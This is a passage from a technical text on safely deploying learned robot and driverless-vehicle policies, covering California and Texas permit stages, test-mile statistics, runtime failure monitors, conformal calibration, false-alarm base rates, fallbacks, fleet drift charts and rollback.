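California divides the approval of driverless taxis between two agencies. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment. The Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger service, and its pilot permits don't allow fares.

Nuro, which makes the driving software for a planned Uber taxi service, has had to go through both systems. AutoTechInsight's *Nuro secures CPUC permit to advance robo-taxi testing in California* reports that the commission gave it a "Drivered Pilot" permit in 2026. EVMagz explains that Nuro could then carry test passengers with a safety driver and, separately, test cars with nobody inside. It could not yet charge for trips or carry passengers without a safety driver.

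The permits also restrict driving conditions. Nuro's driverless testing permit covers Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, day or night, at speeds up to 45 mph, according to Electrek. The tests therefore provide no evidence about faster roads.

In draft rules from 2025, the DMV proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles for cars, and 500,000 for heavy trucks, before a company can move to the next type of permit. Twelve cars would cover 50,000 miles in 28 days. If they had no crashes, that distance would rule out only crash rates above about one per 17,000 miles. Testing over that distance can reveal that a system is plainly not ready, but it can't show that a system is as safe as a human driver.

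Texas has no such sequence of stages. Since May 2026, a 2025 law has required companies to have state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially. The company certifies, among other things, that its vehicles can obey traffic laws, record data and reach a safe stop if the driving system fails. The law sets no minimum test distance, so companies largely decide the size and order of the stages themselves. The state can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

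### Uber, Nuro and Lucid remove the driver

On 24 November 2026, Uber, Nuro and the carmaker Lucid announced that they had begun testing Lucid Gravity SUVs on public roads in the San Francisco Bay Area with nobody behind the wheel. GeekRadar's *Uber's Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver's seat empty* (2026) reports that employees will take the first driverless rides. The public launch, originally due before the end of 2026, is now planned for the first quarter of 2027. In Houston, the cars still have safety operators.

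Kothari reports in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* that the companies had tested more than 100 of the SUVs with human supervisors. Uber employees had been able to request supervised rides since April. Faisal (2026) reports in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* that Nuro also ran driverless tests on a closed course in Las Vegas, where the vehicles encountered pedestrians and drivers who failed to yield. Driverless tests on public roads began in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale.

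The amount of evidence these tests can provide depends on the number of driverless cars, which the companies have not announced. If ten cars each drove 150 miles a day until the end of March 2027, they would cover about 190,000 miles. A crash-free record would then rule out only rates above one crash per 64,000 miles. With 100 cars, it would rule out rates above one per 635,000. Unless the driverless fleet is large, the decision to launch will have to rest mainly on supervised miles, simulation and closed-course tests, which serve as the prior in the Bishop method.

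Uber plans to deploy at least 35,000 of these taxis. At 150 miles a day each, they would drive more than 5 million miles daily, so a fault that causes a crash once in 10 million miles would cause one about every two days. At the same daily mileage, a test fleet of ten cars would take more than 18 years to cover 10 million miles. Expanding from the first public rides to the full fleet therefore needs its own gates.

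### Aurora puts an observer back

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, began commercial driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston around the start of May 2025. At launch, its trucks had driven just over 1,200 miles without a driver. By the rule of three, that distance is too short to exclude a rate of about one crash per 400 miles. The decision to launch therefore relied on Aurora's earlier supervised driving and its safety case, a structured argument that the trucks were safe enough.

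Within weeks, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, wrote in a company post that the truck manufacturer Paccar had asked for this because the vehicle contained prototype parts. No crash had prompted the change, and Aurora said it didn't consider the observer necessary for safety and that its software would still do all the driving.

Driverless miles with an observer in the car are good evidence about the software if the observer never touches the controls, but they are closer to supervised miles if the observer would step in to prevent a collision, even if that hasn't happened yet. The operator should record the observer's instructions and every intervention, and report these miles separately from miles with an empty seat.

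## Monitoring and fallback

A runtime monitor is software that watches the policy, much like an observer in a driver's seat who can take over. It computes a score from a signal, such as a camera image or the robot's planned movements. If the score exceeds a threshold, control passes to a person or a fallback controller, which has to bring the machine to a safe state.

Most recent research concerns scores and thresholds for robot arms. Researchers have given less attention to what happens after the alarm, and Kim and colleagues describe intervention triggered by uncertainty as immature.

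### What the score measures

The simplest scores measure how unfamiliar the input is. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use two networks for this. The first, g, has random weights that never change. The second, f, learns to reproduce the first one's output on observations from successful runs. The score is the difference between them:

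$$s(o)=\|f(o)-g(o)\|.$$

The two outputs nearly match on a familiar scene o and diverge on an unfamiliar one.

A policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) tested three novelty monitors on a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box. In familiar conditions, the monitors raised false alarms in 2% to 5% of successful runs. When the researchers changed the size of the box, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs, but the monitors raised an alarm in every successful run. Römer and colleagues therefore raise an alarm only if the input is novel and the policy's proposed actions are also unusually varied.

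A second type of score measures disagreement within an ensemble. Engineers train several copies of the policy and measure how far their actions differ, much as Luo and colleagues did with copies of their critic. Running several copies takes more computing time, and copies trained on the same data may agree on a wrong action.

Agia and colleagues' own score measures inconsistency between successive plans. Many robot policies plan a sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. A policy that plans to pass an obstacle on the left, then on the right, then on the left again is probably in trouble. Their score adds up these changes:

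$$\eta_t=\sum_{i<t} D(\pi_i,\pi_{i+1}).$$

Here π_i is the distribution of plans at planning step i, and D measures how much two consecutive distributions differ where they overlap. D compares whole distributions because a policy may have two good ways to do a task, so two single plans could differ even when nothing is wrong.

With the resized boxes, this score detected 99% of failures, with false alarms in 7% of successful runs. However, a policy can act consistently and still put an object in the wrong place, and detection fell to 44% on failures of this kind. Agia and colleagues added a vision-language model to analyze video of the run, which raised detection to 93%, but the model took 14 seconds on average to respond.

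Learned failure predictors are trained on runs labelled as successes or failures. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that takes the policy's internal features as input and adds less than a millisecond per step. The tests included 13 tasks on a real robot arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. On unfamiliar simulated tasks, the better of the network's two versions gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative and 50% for guessing.

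That measure also counts alarms raised after the failure as successes. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts only failures detected by the time they begin, and trains its predictor on the steps before that point. Averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%, the predictor caught 39% to 48% of failures in time on unfamiliar simulated tasks. On unfamiliar tasks with a real robot, it caught 26%, and a version of the SAFE predictor caught 25%. Random alarms at the start of a run would catch 20%, so neither predictor was much use there.

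### Six monitors on the same surgical tasks

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, compared several kinds of monitor on four tasks, including picking up a needle and pulling back artificial tissue. Their own monitor uses recent images and the robot's commands to predict the next camera image, then scores how improbable the actual image is. The table covers 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. The camera-based results use the robot's wrist camera.

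| Score | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable change in the camera view (Huang and colleagues' method) | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Input novelty, density model | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Input novelty, random network | 42.2% | 2.5% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| Spread of planned actions | 29.4% | 0% |
| Vision-language model | 17.8% | 16.2% |

The monitors missed different failures. Ensemble disagreement detected 19 of 20 dropped needles but none of the 20 needle-pickup runs where simulated blood covered the camera. The density model detected all 20 of those runs but only 4 of 20 cases where the needle slipped.

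Huang and colleagues' method also has limits. With a fixed camera instead of the wrist camera, it detected only 46% of failures. The team had deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures, for example by opening the gripper or freezing the image. The method detected 99% of those but 88% of the failures that the policy produced by itself. The 88% figure is better evidence of how the method would perform in use.

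Combining monitors still leaves a trade-off between missed failures and false alarms. Accepting an alarm from either of two monitors catches more failures but, according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), can also increase false alarms. Requiring both to raise an alarm reduces false alarms but misses more failures. When Huang and colleagues required alarms from both cameras, false alarms fell from 2.5% to zero, but detection fell from 95.6% to 45.6%.

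### How conformal calibration sets the threshold

A score needs a threshold, and failures are often too rare or too dangerous to collect for the purpose. Conformal calibration needs only successful runs. Engineers record the highest score in each of N successful runs, sort these peaks from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at

$$\lambda=s_{(k)},\qquad k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where s₍ₖ₎ is the k-th lowest peak and α is the acceptable false-alarm rate. Huang and colleagues used 19 runs and an α of 5%, which makes k equal to 19, so the threshold was the highest of the 19 peaks. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest, and therefore of causing a false alarm.

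This guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of calibration runs, but an engineer has only one set, which may contain no run with a high peak. With 19 runs, there is a 14% chance (0.9 to the power of 19) that every peak falls below the 90th percentile, which puts the true false-alarm rate above 10%. On familiar tasks, Podolinsky and colleagues found that a standard conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in only 57% to 71% of test runs, each with its own split of the data. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the expected share is 62% with 19 calibration runs and a 5% target.

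The guarantee also doesn't cover missed failures. Podolinsky and colleagues' method also uses failed runs, and looks for a threshold that meets both a false-alarm target and an early-detection target. For most targets, it found no such threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 test runs. Where it did find one, both targets held on familiar tasks. When the method finds no threshold before a launch, engineers learn that the monitor can't do what they need.

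Alarm rules often include a short delay to filter out brief spikes. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) requires three consecutive frames above the threshold. On a robot whose policy runs every 400 milliseconds, like the simulated ones in Podolinsky and colleagues' tests, this rule would delay each alarm by 0.8 seconds. But speed alone is a poor goal, because a monitor that raises an alarm at the start of every run has an excellent detection time, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out.

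### Why the guarantee is weakest at launch

The calibration argument holds only if new runs resemble those used for calibration. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) states that its guarantee covers only successful runs in the original conditions. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) adds that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behavior break this assumption of similarity in live use. When deployment begins, the calibration runs usually come from a test site or a simulator, and no live runs exist yet to replace them.

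A failure detector calibrated under ordinary conditions can become less accurate when conditions change. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present FAIL-Detect, which trains and calibrates on successful runs only. They tested it on two-armed robots that folded a towel or wiped up a spill. In some tests the towel started crumpled beside an unfamiliar spatula, or was green instead of white or grey. With thresholds set under ordinary conditions, most of the failure scores they tried performed worse in these tests, and some raised alarms in nearly all successful runs. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successful runs were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm.

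Thresholds calibrated separately for each condition worked better, but they require successful runs in the new condition, which an operator doesn't have on the first day. FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy (the mean of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm) averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robots. These figures are optimistic because they use the best-performing score in each setting, while an operator has to choose one in advance.

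In Podolinsky and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar tasks, the standard threshold met its false-alarm target in at most 21% of runs, while their own method met it in 40% to 86%. The figures for their method exclude runs in which it found no threshold, and those runs were probably harder.

Before launch, engineers can also vary the conditions in the runs used to train and calibrate the monitor. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to these runs, then tested the monitor on a real arm. F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real, rose from 0.75 to 0.81 for one policy and from 0.41 to 0.54 for another. A monitor that always raised an alarm would have scored 0.77 and 0.73. Constant alarms score well here because most of the test runs failed, but the second result is still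 poor.

Online fine-tuning also complicates monitoring, because each update changes the policy that the monitor was calibrated on. A predictor that uses the policy's internal features may need retraining even if the environment stays the same. Podolinsky and colleagues' predictor trains in about 7 seconds, so the obstacle is collecting enough runs of the new policy before it changes again.

### One real alarm in 23

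A low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f},$$

where p is the share of episodes that fail, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Suppose a policy fails once in 1,000 episodes, and its monitor has a 90% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate. In 1,000 episodes there are on average 0.9 real alarms and 20 false ones, so about one alarm in 23 is real.

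This problem doesn't show up in benchmarks because they contain so many failures. In Huang and colleagues' tests, 306 of the 308 alarms were real. If only one episode in 1,000 failed, the same detection and false-alarm rates would mean that only one alarm in 27 was real. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at least 58% to 71% of their monitor's alarms are real, but with their false-alarm targets of 10% or more, this requires at least one episode in eight to fail.

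In the 1-in-1,000 example, half the alarms would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell to 0.09%. Conformal calibration needs about 1,100 successful runs to set a target that low. With 19 runs, it can't set a target below 5%.

Suppose each episode takes two minutes and one person supervises ten robots. In an eight-hour shift, the robots complete 2,400 episodes and the monitor raises about 50 alarms, of which two are real. The supervisor soon learns that almost all alarms are false. If they dismiss half of them without looking, the effective detection rate falls from 90% to 45%, even though the monitor itself works as well as before.

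Having the supervisor watch the robots directly is a poor substitute for the monitor. Laboratory studies of vigilance since the 1940s have found that people watching for rare signals start to miss more of them within about half an hour. Improving the policy makes this worse in one respect, because the supervisor sees fewer failures and gets less practice at dealing with them. It is better to respond to most alarms with a minor intervention, such as slowing the robot for a few seconds, and to call a person only if the score stays high.

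### Time to take over

An alarm prevents harm only if

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{handover}}+t_{\text{recover}}<t_{\text{harm}},$$

where each time is a duration and t_harm runs from the start of the failure to the harm. The cart in the earlier example, moving at 2 m/s, needs 1 metre to brake. Huang and colleagues' monitor raised its alarms 0.98 seconds after a failure began, on average. With that delay, the cart needs 3 metres. If a person then takes three seconds to understand the situation and brake, it needs 9.

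Three seconds may not be enough for a complicated machine such as the humanoid in *ROVE*, whose operators often hesitated after taking over. Remote driving has similar difficulties. In most of the Tesla taxi crashes under remote control, the operator had taken over after the software had already failed to handle the situation.

Automatic recovery avoids waiting for a person, but there is little evidence yet on how well it works. In demonstrations by Podolinsky and colleagues, an alarm paused the policy, a correction moved the gripper towards the right place, and the policy then finished the task. They did not measure how often such corrections succeed.

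### When the fallback is unsafe

Stopping is safe for a robot arm over an empty table, but a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride falls over, and a surgical arm that freezes while gripping tissue keeps pulling on it. Waymo cars have blocked emergency crews by stopping in their way. A Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over, which was also a fallback.

The older controller has a long record, but only in the states it normally produces. Suppose a learned policy, based on a forecast of mild weather, switches off a chiller that must then stay off for two hours. If the afternoon turns hot and the older controller takes over during that time, it can't restart the chiller either, and it may never have handled that load with so few machines.

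The handover therefore has to happen while the fallback can still keep the machine within its limits, which is the same condition an action filter has to meet. Engineers can test this by handing over from many states, including bad ones, first in a simulator and then on the real system under supervision. The rule for returning control to the policy should be stricter than the rule for taking it away. If both use the same threshold, a score that hovers around it will switch control back and forth, and every switch disturbs the machine.

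False alarms make the quality of the fallback more important. In the 1-in-1,000 example, the monitor causes about 21 handovers per 1,000 episodes and catches 0.9 failures. If more than one handover in 23 failed, and a failed handover did as much harm as a missed failure, the system would be safer without the monitor.

### Detecting drift across a fleet

Some problems are too small to see in one machine. If supervisors normally step in 20 times a day across a fleet, a rise to 25 is hard to tell from chance on any one day, but it becomes clear over a week or two. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the daily excess:

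$$S_t=\max\big(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-m_t-k\big).$$

Here x_t is the number of events on day t, m_t the number expected at the normal rate for that day's mileage, and k a small allowance that stops ordinary variation from accumulating. The chart raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit h.

With k = 2.5 and h = 22, a CUSUM chart would detect the rise from 20 to 25 events per day after about nine days on average. A daily limit that raises an alarm at 34 or more events would take about 20 days and give more false alarms. CUSUM is less useful for sudden, large changes, which a daily limit catches almost as quickly.

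The CUSUM chart compares the fleet's current results with its past results, so a decline could reflect either a worse policy or harder conditions. Behdin and colleagues list four reasons why conditions change after launch: the policy's own actions alter its surroundings, the surroundings change for other reasons, operators change the goals, and new situations appear. A canary test isolates the effect of a new version better because it runs the old and new versions at the same time. CUSUM can still be used once the old version is no longer running.

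Totals can also hide a local fault. If events triple in a city that normally accounts for a tenth of the fleet's count, the total rises by only 20%. Separate charts for each city, road type and software version would reveal the fault sooner but produce more false alarms. Engineers should also check recent data before using it to update the expected rate, because otherwise a slow decline would be treated as normal.

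### Rollback and shared faults

Rolling back to the previous version is usually the quickest response to a bad update. This works if the update caused the problem, but the old version may do no better if conditions have changed, for example because of new roadworks or a worn pump.

The old version may also no longer fit the machine. In Luo and colleagues' trial, the policy's 47°F setting met the temperature limit only because one sensor read too high. If a technician fixed the sensor and the policy adapted, a later rollback would restore a setting that no longer met the limit. For a policy that learns online, engineers also have to decide what to do with the critic and the stored live data, since restoring only the actor would leave it training on the same faulty scores. They should save complete snapshots and check an old version against current conditions before relying on it.

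Machines that run the same software have the same faults, as the three Waymo cars in one closed construction zone showed. Their monitors share faults too. If two monitors each miss 10% of failures independently, only 1% of failures get past both, but if they are copies of one monitor and receive the same input, they miss the same 10%.

A shared fault can also overwhelm the fallback. Suppose 1,000 taxis stop at once because of an unfamiliar road sign, and 20 remote operators need three minutes for each car. The last passengers would wait two and a half hours while the stopped cars blocked traffic. A fallback that works for one car therefore needs a separate test with many cars stopping together. Updating the fleet in batches limits this risk when the fault is in new software, but not when a change in the world exposes an old fault in every car at once.

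### Sudden harm and unsafe successes

Some harm happens too fast for an alarm to prevent it. A glass pushed off a 75 cm table hits the floor in 0.4 seconds, less than half the average delay of Huang and colleagues' monitor. Only a warning before the push would help, and early prediction of failures is still weak on unfamiliar tasks. Limits on speed and force are more dependable in such cases because they reduce the damage without detecting anything.

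Most of these monitors also rely on labels that record whether the robot completed its task, not whether it did so safely. In Peng and colleagues' changed Clutter scenes, about half of the strongest policy's successful runs were unsafe. Calibrating a monitor on successful runs would count the unsafe ones as normal and set the threshold so that runs like them rarely cause an alarm. To avoid this, engineers would have to check every calibration run for violations and leave out the unsafe ones.
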